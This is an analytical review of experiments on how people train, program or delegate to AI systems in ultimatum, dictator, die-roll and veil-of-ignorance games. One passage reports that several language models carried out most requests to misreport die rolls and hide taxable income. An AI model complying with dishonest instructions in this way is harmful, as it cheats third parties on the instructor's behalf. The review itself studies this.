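People who chose to read a page about data use are probably not typical. They may be more careful, keener to influence the AI, or more attached to social norms. Brethel-Haurwitz and colleagues found that people who report more everyday, socially approved kindness reject more unfair offers. Readers might therefore have rejected more offers whatever the page said.

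The right comparison for readers would be with people in the uninformed group who would have read the page given the chance, but nobody can identify them. Still, if reading has no effect and readers are simply stricter people, the non-readers should be more lenient than average, because their group excludes those stricter people.

Treiman and colleagues found that non-readers behaved similarly to the uninformed group, which favours a real effect of reading, but only slightly. Suppose the uninformed group rejects 60 percent of unfair offers, and one in five people in the informed group is a reader who rejects 80 percent. If neither reading nor knowing about the training changes anything, the informed group should also average 60 percent, so its non-readers must reject 55 percent. An experiment with a few hundred people could easily miss that 5-point difference.

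The same example casts doubt on the conclusion that awareness alone does nothing. Perhaps the non-readers were lenient people who would normally have rejected 55 percent, and knowing about the training raised them to 60. They would then match the uninformed group, and the comparison would hide the effect of awareness. When people choose whether to read, neither readers nor non-readers have a proper control group.

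In the earlier experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to hear about the training. Those who heard about it rejected more unfair offers, with estimates of the average increase across everyone in the training groups ranging from roughly 0.36 to 0.69 standard deviations. Fewer than half the participants in 2026 chose to read. If only that kind of person responds to news of AI training, and the earlier samples were similar, the response among them must have been more than twice the average, or above 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations. If only one person in five is a reader, the response must have been five times the average, or 1.8 to almost 3.5 standard deviations.

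A short message is unlikely to have effects that large. More likely, many people who would have skipped an optional page responded when they couldn't avoid the message. So the response probably depends on taking in the information as well as on the type of person who reads it.

The second experiment of 2026 compared brief disclosures with detailed ones. People spent about the same amount of time on each, and their behaviour changed by about as much, so longer disclosures don't seem to make people reject more offers. This agrees with the 2023 study, in which a few facts about the training were enough to change behaviour.

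Similar reading times for texts of different lengths also mean that people skimmed the longer one or stopped early. They may have learned roughly the same few facts from each, so the experiment may have varied the amount of text more than what people learned. It also doesn't rule out that people who read the notice differ from those who don't, because it changed the notice's length without controlling who read it. To settle that, researchers would have to show the information to randomly chosen participants who can't skip it, then check that they understood it.

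### The explanations that survive

Future gain explains at most a small part of why trainers reject unfair offers. They rejected them when the benefit would go to strangers, and again when accepting would have paid them more both now and later. Reciprocity explains the behavior little better, since it predicts that people would stop rejecting unfair offers when nobody will meet the AI, and would train a responding AI to accept other people's low offers.

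The evidence that trainers reject offers out of concern for future participants is mixed. In the 2026 study, people rejected more offers after reading about an AI meant for future participants, which fits such concern. But people also rejected more when nobody in the study would meet the AI, and a trainer who cares about other people's earnings has no good reason to teach an AI to refuse their offers. Trainers may differ in whether they care about future participants or about the fairness norm itself.

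Anger at low offers probably explains many of the rejections in every group, including the control group. It can explain the difference between the groups only if people also think refusing has a greater effect when an AI is learning from it, in which case they are not just reacting to the offer.

The wish to uphold fair splits fits the results best, but demand effects remain a serious alternative explanation. Non-readers didn't respond to a bare mention of training, but the participants who read optional information in a study may also be the ones who try hardest to be good participants.

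Changing who meets the AI won't separate these two explanations, because both predict more rejections in every version. Researchers could instead tell some trainers that they expect more rejections and others that they expect fewer, and measure how far the answers move. If the answers move much less than they did with the training message, the wish to please cannot explain most of the effect. Researchers could also raise the stakes. Rejecting $3 costs only 0.6 cents in expectation, and if it cost more, people who reject to please the researcher should stop sooner than people who care about the split.

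## Dictator game choices that train an algorithm

A dictator can set an AI a fair example by giving money away, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game can do so only by destroying her own money and the proposer's. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had students divide money 30 times to train an algorithm, which then made further divisions itself. Dictators who heard that the algorithm would also decide for strangers were no more generous, unless they might end up with the receiver's share themselves. Every dictator in the study was training the algorithm, including those in the comparison groups, which explains much of the apparent conflict with the ultimatum game result.

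### Thirty choices and a prediction

Students at Goethe University Frankfurt took part online in the summer of 2020. Each first earned 1,200 points, worth 12 euros, by searching grids of zeros and ones for a given sequence. The researchers then paired them at random and made one member of each pair the dictator for the whole session. Both had done the same work, so neither had a better claim to the money.

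In each of 30 rounds, the dictator chose between two splits. Option X always gave her at least as much as option Y. In an invented example, X gives her 800 points and the receiver 400, while Y gives them 600 each. In some rounds X was better for both players, so choosing it wasn't selfish. The most useful rounds are those where X gave the dictator more and Y gave the receiver more. Choosing Y in those rounds is generous, though it doesn't always make the split more equal. In a third of all rounds, the receiver was ahead whatever the dictator chose, so giving him more widened the gap.

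After round 30, a random forest made the next choice. This standard machine learning method combines many decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no rules. The researchers' program built ten trees from random portions of the dictator's choices, using the four payoffs in each round and their sums and differences. Each tree then selected X or Y for a new pair of splits, and the majority selection became the algorithm's choice. Participants received the payoffs from one randomly drawn round of the first 30, plus the payoffs from the algorithm's choice, so the algorithm's one decision counted for as much as all the dictator's own decisions together.

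Unlike the 2023 ultimatum experiments, this experiment used a real algorithm that learned from people's choices and acted on what it learned. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports a companion experiment with the same rounds and method, in which the forest correctly predicted 84 percent of choices it had not seen. Dictators in that experiment chose X about 74 percent of the time, so the forest was only about ten percentage points more accurate than a program that always guessed X.

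### Adding strangers, then adding risk

The first experiment had 161 dictators in five groups of 30 to 34. All of them knew before their first choice that their choices would train the algorithm. The groups differed in whom the algorithm would pay.

| Group | Whom the algorithm's choices pay | Generous choices when interests conflict | Weight on the receiver's money when the dictator is behind | Weight when she is ahead |
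|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Her own pair | 34.0% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Externality | Her own pair and a future pair | 31.7% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Offspring | The same, and she later gets half of what the future dictator gets | 27.0% | −0.04 | 0.34 |
| Switch | Her own pair, with a 50 percent chance that the two payments swap | 41.8% | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Offspring Switch | As in Offspring, with a 50 percent chance that she gets half of the future receiver's pay instead | 51.6% | 0.25 | 0.51 |

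The weights come from a model close to Fehr and Schmidt's. It values a split at

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × the other's payoff

where w can differ depending on whether the dictator is behind or ahead. A w of zero is pure selfishness, and at 0.5 she cares only about the total. When she is ahead, w is the same thing as Fehr and Schmidt's β. When she is behind, it is their α with the sign reversed, so a positive w means that she would pay to help someone who already has more than she does.

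Hearing about a future pair did not measurably change behaviour: generous choices were 2.3 percentage points less common in Externality than in Baseline (p = 0.71). A financial stake in the future dictator's pay had no significant effect either. When the possible swap was added to that stake, generous choices rose from 27.0 percent in Offspring to 51.6 percent in Offspring Switch (p < 0.001), a difference that remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

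The averages fit the description that people became more generous only when the algorithm could hurt them. But every group in the study trained an algorithm, so the study can't show whether training by itself makes dictators more generous. It shows what happens when people who are already training an algorithm learn that it will affect others too.

The finding of no effect is also imprecise. With 34 dictators in each group, the margin of error for the difference between Baseline and Externality is about 12 points. Hearing about the future pair could have raised generous choices by as much as 10 points without the experiment detecting it.

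### How much of the change was self-interest

A possible swap gives even a selfish dictator a reason to care what the receiver gets. In Offspring Switch, she collects one payment from her own choices, one from the algorithm's choice for her pair, and half of a future payment that is equally likely to be the dictator's or the receiver's. If D and R are what a choice pays the dictator and the receiver, her expected pay is

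2D + ¼(D + R)

R carries a tenth of the total weight, so a purely selfish person would act as if w were 0.1. In Switch, the swap applies to a full payment, so expected pay is D + ½(D + R). R then carries a quarter of the total weight, and a purely selfish person would act as if w were 0.25.

In an earlier version of the paper, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021) wrote that selfish choices still maximised a dictator's expected pay in these groups. The later version corrects this and reports that a dictator who wanted only money would choose Y in 20 percent of rounds in Offspring Switch and 30 percent in Switch.

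Self-interest still looks too weak to explain the whole change. Between Offspring and Offspring Switch, w rose by 0.29 when dictators were behind and by 0.16 when they were ahead, while money alone would explain a rise of 0.1. Even that figure is probably an overestimate, because the future dictator's choices would supply half of the training data for the future pair, halving the first dictator's influence. Some people may also have chosen Y as insurance, since an even split pays the same whether or not the payments swap.

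Klockmann and colleagues interpret the result using philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose society's rules without knowing their own place in it. On this reading, dictators considered the future pair only when they could imagine being either person in it.

The most direct test of this idea compares Switch with Offspring Switch, because dictators in both groups faced a swap but only those in Offspring Switch affected a future pair. Dictators made the generous choice 41.8 percent of the time in Switch and 51.6 percent in Offspring Switch (p = 0.039). After the more lenient of the researchers' corrections, this difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. To show that the future pair mattered only when dictators faced a swap, its effect must also be larger with a swap than without one. A rough calculation from the published standard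 errors gives a difference of 17 percentage points between the two effects, with a margin of error of 14. That is decent evidence that the future pair mattered more under risk, but the result needs replication because each group had only about 30 people.

It is also odd that the stronger financial incentive had the weaker effect. Moving from Baseline to Switch should have raised a selfish person's w by 0.25, but the observed weights rose by only 0.04 and 0.10, and neither change was statistically significant. The future pair may have made people think differently about the swap, or the Offspring group, the least generous of the five, may have happened to include some unusually selfish students.

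An algorithm trained on the dictators' choices under risk would also learn to increase the total payoff at least as much as to share it evenly. Dictators in Offspring Switch were more generous than those in Switch, most clearly when they were behind under either option, so that giving more increased inequality. When Y produced the larger total, dictators in Offspring Switch chose X in 27 percent of rounds, compared with 38 percent in Switch. When X produced the larger total, both groups chose it more than 90 percent of the time.

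These dictators also took longer, spending 13.9 seconds on each choice against 9.9 in Offspring, including a compulsory three-second wait. If generosity towards people affected by an AI were mainly intuitive, as Treiman and colleagues suggest for the ultimatum game, the more generous group should not have been slower. However, the group with a possible swap had more to work out, and the earlier version of the paper reports that it was slower whichever option people chose.

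### One person's share of the training data

Real AI systems rarely learn from a single person. In the companion experiment, Klockmann and colleagues varied how much of the training data came from each dictator. They compared 127 dictators in four groups, including the Baseline group of 34 from the first experiment.

| Dictator's share of the training data | Whom the algorithm pays | Generous choices when interests conflict | Compared with Baseline |
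|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Baseline) | Her own pair | 34.0% | – |
| 100% | Only another pair | 31.5% | p = 0.69 |
| 50% | Her own pair and an earlier pair | 19.9% | p = 0.010 |
| 1% | Her own pair | 19.7% | p = 0.019 |

The second result holds, in that people chose more selfishly when they supplied only part of the training data. Sharing the training with one other person, and so supplying half the data, reduced generosity as much as supplying a hundredth of it.

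The researchers considered two explanations for why someone with less influence over the algorithm might be more selfish. Less of her future pay depends on each choice, so she might take more now to make up for it. Or she might feel less responsible for the outcome and use that as an excuse. One group trained an algorithm only for another pair, so its members couldn't affect their own later pay. They were still about as generous as the Baseline group, which is evidence for the responsibility explanation and against the financial one.

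A third possibility is that people were responding sensibly to their reduced influence rather than making excuses. If dictators give money away partly to teach the algorithm, they have much less reason to give when 99 other people are also teaching it. This could explain the drop at 1 percent, but it fits badly with the drop at 50 percent, where the presence of a second teacher seems to have mattered more than the loss of influence. Dictators with a half share influenced two payments, a full one to their own pair and a half-sized one to the earlier pair. Half the influence over one and a half payments is three quarters of what a Baseline dictator had, so their motivation to teach should have fallen only a little.

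Both significant comparisons use the same 34 Baseline dictators, so an unusually generous Baseline group would inflate both. That probably doesn't fully explain the results, since the separate group that trained only for another pair was nearly as generous.

The experiment's evidence about beliefs is weaker. After making their choices, dictators in the three other groups guessed which option the algorithm deciding for their own pair would pick in several rounds. Those who expected it to choose selfishly had made more selfish choices themselves, most clearly among people whose choices trained an algorithm only for another pair. The researchers see this as a sign that people responsible for others look to what others do. But people who had already chosen may have assumed that others were like themselves. The differences between groups are also small relative to their margins of error.

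### Setting the dictators beside the responders

Treiman and colleagues found that responders paid to train an AI that only strangers would meet. The headline result of the first dictator experiment suggests that people ignore such strangers unless they themselves are also at risk. These findings come from different comparisons. The ultimatum experiments compared people who trained an AI for others with people who trained none. The dictator experiment compared people who trained an algorithm for their own pair with people who trained it for their own pair and a future one.

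The two sets of experiments had similar results where they can be compared directly. Responders in the ultimatum game rejected unfair offers about equally often whether they trained an AI for themselves or for others. Dictators with full control of the training data were about equally generous whether the algorithm would pay their own pair or another pair.

In the companion experiment, dictators who supplied 1 percent of the data are a rough substitute for the missing control group because they had almost no effect on what the algorithm learned. Dictators who trained an algorithm entirely for another pair made generous choices 12 percentage points more often than this group, with a margin of error of about 11 points. That converts roughly to a difference of 0.55 standard deviations, within the range of 0.36 to 0.69 found for responders. The researchers did not report this comparison, and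 the size of the difference is very uncertain, but its direction matches the ultimatum results.

It is an imperfect substitute, because people with a 1 percent share still knew that an AI was learning from them. Sharing the training with 99 others may have made them more selfish than they would have been with no AI involved. In that case, sole trainers might be behaving as dictators ordinarily do, and training would have no effect of its own.

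If a real difference between responders and dictators remains, the most likely reason is who gains and loses from the training. An AI that learns to make fair offers benefits everyone who later receives one, and if the AI's earnings go to no one, nobody loses money. The dictators' algorithm divided money between two people, so teaching it to be generous took money from a future dictator and gave it to a future receiver. Someone who cared about both had no obvious reason to change her choices, except where a generous split also raised the total. Klockmann and colleagues suggest that dictators in the companion experiment who trained an algorithm only for another pair may have felt some kinship with that pair's dictator.

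Punishing and giving also have different motives, since nobody has treated the dictator badly. In Baseline, the weight that dictators put on the receiver's money when they had less than the receiver corresponds to a Fehr-Schmidt α of about −0.08, while published estimates average 0.467. Students who had less than their partner apparently didn't resent it, so there was little resentment for news of AI training to increase, as it may in responders.

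Generosity also cost the dictators more. Each euro they gave up on the screen cost them 3.3 cents in expectation, because the researchers paid out one round in 30 in full. A dollar given up in the 2023 ultimatum experiments cost 0.2 cents. Giving up money was about 16 times as expensive for the dictators, before counting the effect of a generous choice on what the algorithm would later pay them. The responders might be less willing to set an example at that price. But cost can't explain why dictators ignored the future pair, since the Baseline and Externality groups faced the same prices.

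Finally, the dictators knew far more about how the algorithm would learn. They read how a random forest works and had to answer control questions correctly before starting, whereas the 2023 responders knew only that an AI would learn from them. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain why the dictators did not respond to the future pair. The instructions may also have encouraged dictators to show their real preferences, because they described an algorithm that would predict what the dictator herself would prefer. The phrase "Offer used to train AI" leaves room for the idea that the AI should learn how one ought to behave.

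Adding two groups would show how much these differences matter. One would be dictators who play the same 30 rounds with no algorithm learning from them, and the other would be ultimatum responders who are told that they supply 1 percent of the training data. If the responders' extra rejections disappeared, the willingness to pay in the ultimatum experiments would depend on a degree of personal influence that people rarely have over a real AI.

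## Setting an AI's rule in advance: delegation experiments and surveys

Someone who sets an agent's rule decides what it will do and knows beforehand what that will cost them, whereas people who train an AI by example can only influence what it does. Experiments in which people set rules have had mixed results on whether they hold an agent to a higher standard than themselves. The results seem to depend partly on whether people have to state the rule explicitly.

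### Programming an agent to bargain

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) found in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* that people who bargained through an agent made slightly fairer offers than people who bargained directly. Participants programmed the agent by entering their decisions on a form, and the agent carried them out exactly.

In the first experiment, 197 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk each divided 20 lottery tickets with a stranger twice, once in an ultimatum game and once in an impunity game, where a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Each game had a $30 prize. Averaged over the two games, programmers offered 7.22 tickets (36 percent) and direct players 6.39 (32 percent; p = 0.043). The difference of 0.83 tickets has a margin of error of about 0.8, so the true effect could be close to zero. If the participants all competed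 for the same prize in each game, a ticket was worth only a cent or two, and the programmers' extra generosity cost them about as much.

In the ultimatum game, a higher offer may not be a sacrifice. The strangers were really a computer script, which always accepted 10 tickets or more, accepted 8 or 9 three times out of four, accepted 4 to 7 one time in four and refused anything lower. A proposer who offered 10 tickets kept 10, while one who offered 8 kept 9 on average and one who offered 4 kept 4 on average. Participants did not know the script, but a selfish player who guessed it would have offered half. De Melo and colleagues report that programmers were also fairer in the impunity game, where a refusal could not hurt them, so fear of refusal is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

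Programming had a larger effect on responders. In the second experiment, 198 participants received unfair offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. Direct players decided when the offer arrived, while programmers had already told their agents what to do with each possible offer. Programmers accepted 39 percent of the unfair offers, compared with 62 percent for direct players (p < 0.001), again averaged over both games. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, near the top of the range that Treiman and colleagues found for responders who trained an AI.

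Using an agent seems to have made no difference in itself. In a third experiment, with 300 participants, some responders had no agent but still decided in advance, using the strategy method. They accepted 46 percent of unfair offers, compared with 45 percent for responders who programmed an agent and 60 percent for those who played directly.

De Melo and colleagues think that people who must plan for every case look for a rule that covers them all, and so fall back on social norms. This explanation fits the responders, who had to plan for every offer from 0 to 20 tickets. It fits the proposers less well, because they only had to choose an offer, as direct players did. Another, simpler explanation for the responders is that an offer of 2 looks worse on a list that also contains 10, and that turning down 2 tickets is easier before anyone has offered them.

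In the fourth experiment, fairness is hard to tell from toughness. Its 96 participants sold mobile phones to a buyer who conceded almost nothing, and they earned no tickets unless they reached a deal. Some sold directly, and others programmed an agent by deciding on example offers. Only 23 percent of the programmers got a deal, compared with 44 percent of direct sellers (p = 0.036), and their last demands averaged 484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307. Sellers did not know what the buyer stood to gain, so the programmers' higher demands could have been a stand against unfairness or an attempt to get more. De Melo and colleagues treat them as concern for fairness. Yet in their review of earlier work, they list similar toughness, found by Grosz and colleagues, as a sign that people program agents to behave less fairly.

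### Programming a vehicle to cooperate

Experiments with autonomous vehicles provide better evidence that people will program an agent to hold back. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that people cooperated more when they programmed a vehicle than when they dealt with others directly, in situations where individual and collective interests conflict. The sample was also much larger, at 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

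According to the summary in Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, short-term selfish rewards mattered less to people who were programming their vehicles. The effect held when participants could reprogram the vehicles during the interaction, and it also appeared in an abstract dilemma without vehicles. Participants adjusted their programs to how their counterparts behaved, so their cooperation was not unconditional.

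*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* likewise found that people cooperated more when they acted through programmed vehicles. It also found that when the system made the decisions and participants could change them, a more cooperative starting point led to a more cooperative result. Some of what looks like willingness to pay may therefore be reluctance to change a setting. Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that after interacting with an artificial agent, people often dramatically changed which negotiating tactics and norms they endorsed.

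### Rules, examples and goals

Delegation had the opposite effect when honesty was at stake instead of fairness. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) had participants report ten die rolls they saw in private, for 1 cent per point. Honest reporting earned 35 cents on average, and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Honesty therefore cost about 25 cents, five times what a responder in the 2023 ultimatum experiments gave up in expectation by rejecting every unfair offer.

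In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reported, and on what instructions | What the participant had to do | Share who chose honesty |
|---|---|---|
| The participant herself | Report each of the ten rolls | About 95% |
| A machine, from rules | State which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
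| A machine, from examples | Choose one of three sets of example reports: honest, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A machine, from a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar figures for those who did.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral cost of cheating, meaning the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or to others. To cheat by writing rules, a participant has to tell the machine to report a 2 as a 6. If she picks a set of examples or turns a dial, she can leave that step to the machine and tell herself that she never asked for a lie. Ignorance of what the machine would do is a less likely explanation, at least for the examples, because when the researchers showed the sets to other people, the most common prediction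 was correct for each set.

The 15 percent figure may exaggerate the effect of the dial. The dial had seven settings, and if only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, someone who turned it at random would have counted as honest one time in seven. A participant could also have chosen a middle setting without wanting any false reports. The main findings still held, though, when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead.

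In a third study, 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. By the participants' own description, about 25 percent of these instructions asked for cheating, about the same as with rules, presumably because people writing a request also have to state what they want. The researchers found no clear sign that people asked for more cheating from machines than from human agents. In a tax version of the task, where 35 percent of declared earnings went to the Red Cross, people intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of their income and human agents 85.0 percent. The form of the instruction therefore mattered much more than whether a person or a machine received it.

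Human agents complied with only about 25 to 40 percent of requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, complied with about 60 percent in the tax task and 95 percent in the die task. A human agent can pay to uphold a norm that the person instructing her has dropped, but when a machine simply follows instructions, only the person giving them can pay to uphold the norm.

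### Why planning ahead had opposite effects

People who stated rules for the die rolls had to decide in advance what would happen in every possible case, much as de Melo's responders did. Honesty fell from 95 percent to 75 percent, a drop that Köbis and colleagues had not expected. If planning for every case makes people fall back on norms, reports should have become more honest, so planning ahead is evidently not enough to make people stricter.

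One possible reason is that the rules restrained different people. A responder who tells her agent to refuse an offer of 2 tickets is punishing someone else's stinginess, while a participant who tells a machine to report honestly is limiting only herself. People may be glad to set rules for others and look for leeway in rules that bind themselves. But the vehicle experiments don't fit this explanation, because participants programmed more cooperation even though they gave something up by cooperating.

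Who is harmed may matter more. A false die report takes a few cents from a research budget, whereas a low offer or a selfish vehicle hurts another participant. This would explain why people programmed better behaviour in the bargaining and vehicle experiments and worse behaviour in the die task. But it isn't a complete explanation either, because the Red Cross lost money in the tax task and people still intended machines to hide about 17 percent of their income.

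Neither set of experiments varied the form of instruction while people divided money with each other. Researchers could do this by having some participants state an exact split of $10 for their agent and others set a dial between "be fair" and "maximise my earnings". If the dial led to much stingier splits, people's willingness to pay for a fair agent would depend heavily on how explicitly they had to ask for an unfair one. The existing results make stingier splits likely, but people might hold back more when the money would otherwise go to a named person than when it comes from a research budget.

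### Choosing a principle before knowing one's place

A rule can also cover a whole group, and how much each member gives up under it then depends on their position in the group. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,508 participants to see how knowing one's position affects the choice of rule.

Each participant harvested trees in a group with three other players, who were really bots. The players' fields differed in density, and participants expected a bonus for each tree. An AI assistant would add to the harvest, either by helping the players with dense fields so as to collect as many trees as possible, or by helping the players who were worst off. Some participants chose between these principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, before learning which field was theirs, while others already knew their field.

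In four of the five studies, the veil made people more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst off. It multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.2 and 2.6 in the two largest studies, and by 9.3 and 4.5 in two smaller ones. The veil had no clear effect in the fifth study (p = 0.21), where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" but still showed participants charts of the harvests. The wording evidently accounts for some of the effect. A principle that mentions "the players who are most disadvantaged" may prompt people to think about fairness, or hint at the answer a decent person would give.

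A choice made behind the veil doesn't clearly show that someone is paying for fairness. Helping the dense fields yields more trees in total, so a player who might get any field lowers her expected bonus by choosing to help the worst off. But that choice also protects her if she draws a poor field, so a selfish, cautious player could make it too. Klockmann and colleagues faced the same difficulty when a random swap could give dictators the receiver's pay.

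Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more than caution. In the first study, participants' general attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while mentions of fairness in their explanations accounted for 51.2 percent. This comparison favors fairness because participants gave their explanations after choosing. Someone who has just picked the principle that helps the disadvantaged will naturally describe it as fair, whatever her reason for picking it. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were bots, and the veil still made them more likely to choose the principle that helps the worst off (p = 0.049). No other person could benefit from that choice, so some of the effect in the other studies probably also comes from participants insuring themselves against being worst off, or from a habit of choosing what sounds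 fair.

The veil of ignorance can also lead people to choose what is best overall rather than favour the worst off. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) found this in seven experiments with over 6,000 participants, reported in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. The veil stops people from favouring their own position, but what they choose instead seems to depend on the options they are given.

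### The people who knew they would lose

The only participants who knowingly gave up money for fairness were those who knew they had a dense field and still chose to help the worst off, and they were a minority. Two of the researchers, Gabriel and McKee (2023), say in *How can we build human values into AI?* that people who knew their field tended to choose whichever principle benefited them. Their chart shows that slightly under a quarter of those who knew their field chose to help the worst off, compared with slightly under three quarters behind the veil. The chart doesn't separate players by field, but badly placed players had a selfish reason to choose this principle, so the share among well-placed players was probably no more than a quarter.

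These players risked at most £1.50, the maximum harvesting bonus, and probably much less, because the assistant supplied only part of each harvest. The researchers ultimately paid everyone the full £1.50 regardless of their choices, but participants didn't know this when they chose, so their choices are still evidence of willingness to pay.

After the harvest, the researchers drew a new field for each participant and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some participants who had chosen to help the worst off, and had received that help in a poor field, now had a good field where the same principle would give them no help. In the second study, 66 percent of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept their principle, compared with 30 percent of those who had known it.

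Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people stand by choices they make behind the veil. But people who knew they had a poor field could have chosen the principle purely for their own benefit, and those who did would drop it once it stopped benefiting them. Fewer people in the veil group had that motive, because nobody in it knew who would benefit. The veil group would therefore have been more likely to keep the principle even if the veil had changed nobody's values.

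A wish to be consistent doesn't explain the 66 percent very well, because it should also have led people who had chosen to maximise the harvest to keep their principle when they then faced a poor field. Only 29 percent of the veil group and 33 percent of the others did. However, the second round was imaginary, so keeping the principle cost nobody any money.

### What people say they would pay

Surveys have the same weakness as the imaginary round. Asking whether algorithms should be fair, with no drawback attached, doesn't show what people would give up for fairness. A survey can measure that only if the fairer algorithm comes with a drawback, such as a higher fee, a longer wait or more errors. The delegation and veil experiments never asked participants how large a drawback they would accept.

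In a choice experiment, respondents pick repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, and the researcher works out how much weight they give to each. Suppose people choose between two programs that screen loan applications, one of which treats two groups of applicants equally but charges a higher monthly fee. If the value of a program to a respondent is

F × fairness − P × price

where fairness is 1 for the equal program and 0 for the other, she is willing to pay F/P for fairness. With F = 10 and P = 2 per dollar, that is $5 a month.

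Respondents tend to say they would pay more than they really do, a gap economists call hypothetical bias. They don't have to give up groceries or rent money to pay an imaginary fee, so they give it too little weight. If they weigh price half as heavily as they would with real money, the price weight P falls from 2 to 1 and their apparent willingness to pay doubles to $10. Respondents may also want to look decent to the researcher. Others answer as citizens, saying what a bank ought to do and expecting somebody else to cover most of the bill.

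A researcher can reduce the bias by making the answers binding. She could give respondents real money, tell them she will carry out one of their choices, picked at random, and deduct the fee if that choice was the fairer program.

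## Rejecting unfair offers from machines and from people

A responder who rejects a machine's low offer gives up real money, so her choice avoids the hypothetical bias of a survey answer. If nobody has mentioned training, she also has little reason to expect the machine to learn from her refusal. Researchers have compared such refusals with refusals of human offers since the 1990s, using machines that range from a random draw to a large language model. The older experiments mostly found that people punish machines less than they punish other people. Newer results are mixed, partly because the experiments gave participants different ideas of what the machine was, whether it had chosen its offer, and who would get the money it kept.

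### Offers from a computer

Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, had a computer draw divisions at random. Responders accepted unequal divisions more often when they came from the draw than when another participant had proposed them. A random draw gives both players the same chance of the larger share, so a responder can think the procedure fair even if she dislikes the result. Because the computer only made the draw, responders might have accepted unequal divisions just as often from a roll of dice. The finding is therefore better evidence that people punish unfair intentions than that they are lenient towards machines.

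The computer had a larger part in an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues (2003), *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*. They scanned the brains of 19 responders, who had each met ten people introduced as their future partners. Each responder then played one round with each person and ten with a computer, with $10 to divide each time. Before each offer, the screen showed the partner's photograph and name, or a picture of a computer. The researchers had fixed all the offers in advance, so the people and the computer appeared to offer the same amounts.

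Responders rejected about 49 percent of the $2 offers and 60 percent of the $1 offers that seemed to come from people. They rejected significantly fewer from the computer (p = 0.003 at $2 and p = 0.02 at $1). The article plots the rejection rates for the computer's offers without giving the numbers, but the test statistics imply roughly 17 percent at $2 and 34 percent at $1.

The gaps of around 30 percentage points are large, but they come from 19 people who each saw these amounts only twice per type of partner. The tests also seem to treat each person's two answers as if they came from different people, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Sanfey and colleagues don't explain in the article whether the computer supposedly chose its offers, or whether anyone received its share. Some responders may have thought of it as a random device like the one in Blount's study.

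In *Gut feelings and the reaction to perceived inequity*, Dunn, Evans and colleagues (2012) told 51 responders that earlier participants had proposed half of the offers and that a computer had generated the other half at random. Each responder decided on 20 offers to split £10, and the researchers would draw one decision for payment. If they paid that one in full, rejecting £2 cost an expected 10 pence.

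Participants rejected unfair offers more often when they came from people than when they came from a computer (p = 0.04). They also said that the unfair offers from people were less fair and made them angrier than the same offers from the computer. Counting fair and unfair offers together, the odds of rejection were about twice as high for offers from people as for offers from the computer (p < 0.01). A stricter analysis did not confirm that this gap was wider for unfair offers than for fair ones (p = 0.13), but responders seldom reject an even split from anyone, which makes it hard to measure a gap for fair offers.

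It is less clear whether people feel less emotion when they reject a computer's offers. In *Affective state and decision-making in the Ultimatum Game*, Van 't Wout, Kahn and colleagues (2006) measured the skin conductance of 30 students, which rises with emotional arousal. Stronger responses were associated with rejecting unfair offers, but only when the offers came from people. Dunn and colleagues also found stronger skin responses to offers that participants went on to reject, but detected no difference between human and computer offers. Rejecting a computer's offer may therefore be emotional too, even if people do it less often.

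### Offers from an AI that people consider rational

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making*, a more recent study, found that people were more likely to accept an unfair offer when they thought it came from a machine. The researchers told participants that they would play a single round over $1, either with another participant or with a recently developed AI. Everyone received an offer of 10 cents. Of the 311 people who thought an AI had made it, 49.2 percent accepted, compared with 37.5 percent of the 315 who thought a person had made it (p = 0.003). The difference of about 12 percentage points has a margin of error of about 8.

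Half the participants rejected the AI's offer, and each gave up 10 cents for certain by doing so. This is the more striking result for the question of costly punishment. In the 2023 training experiments, rejecting every unfair offer cost a participant about 5 cents in expectation, so a single refusal here cost about twice as much, even though there was no AI to train. The researchers chose a single round partly so that participants could not hope to teach their opponent anything by refusing.

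The researchers attribute the leniency towards AI to people's beliefs about how it decides. In a survey, 100 people rated decision-makers on a scale from 1 for "feeling" to 9 for "reason". They gave an AI 8.35 on average and a typical person 4.33. After the ultimatum game, participants rated how far the other player had relied on reason and on feeling. Those who saw the proposer as more rational were more likely to have accepted the offer, and the researchers conclude that this belief accounts for the whole effect of facing an AI.

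That conclusion is too strong. The path through belief accounts for about 70 percent of the effect, by a rough calculation from the published coefficients. The researchers also measured the belief after the choice, and they acknowledge that participants may have adjusted it to fit what they had done. For example, someone who has just accepted 10 cents may prefer to think the other player was being reasonable.

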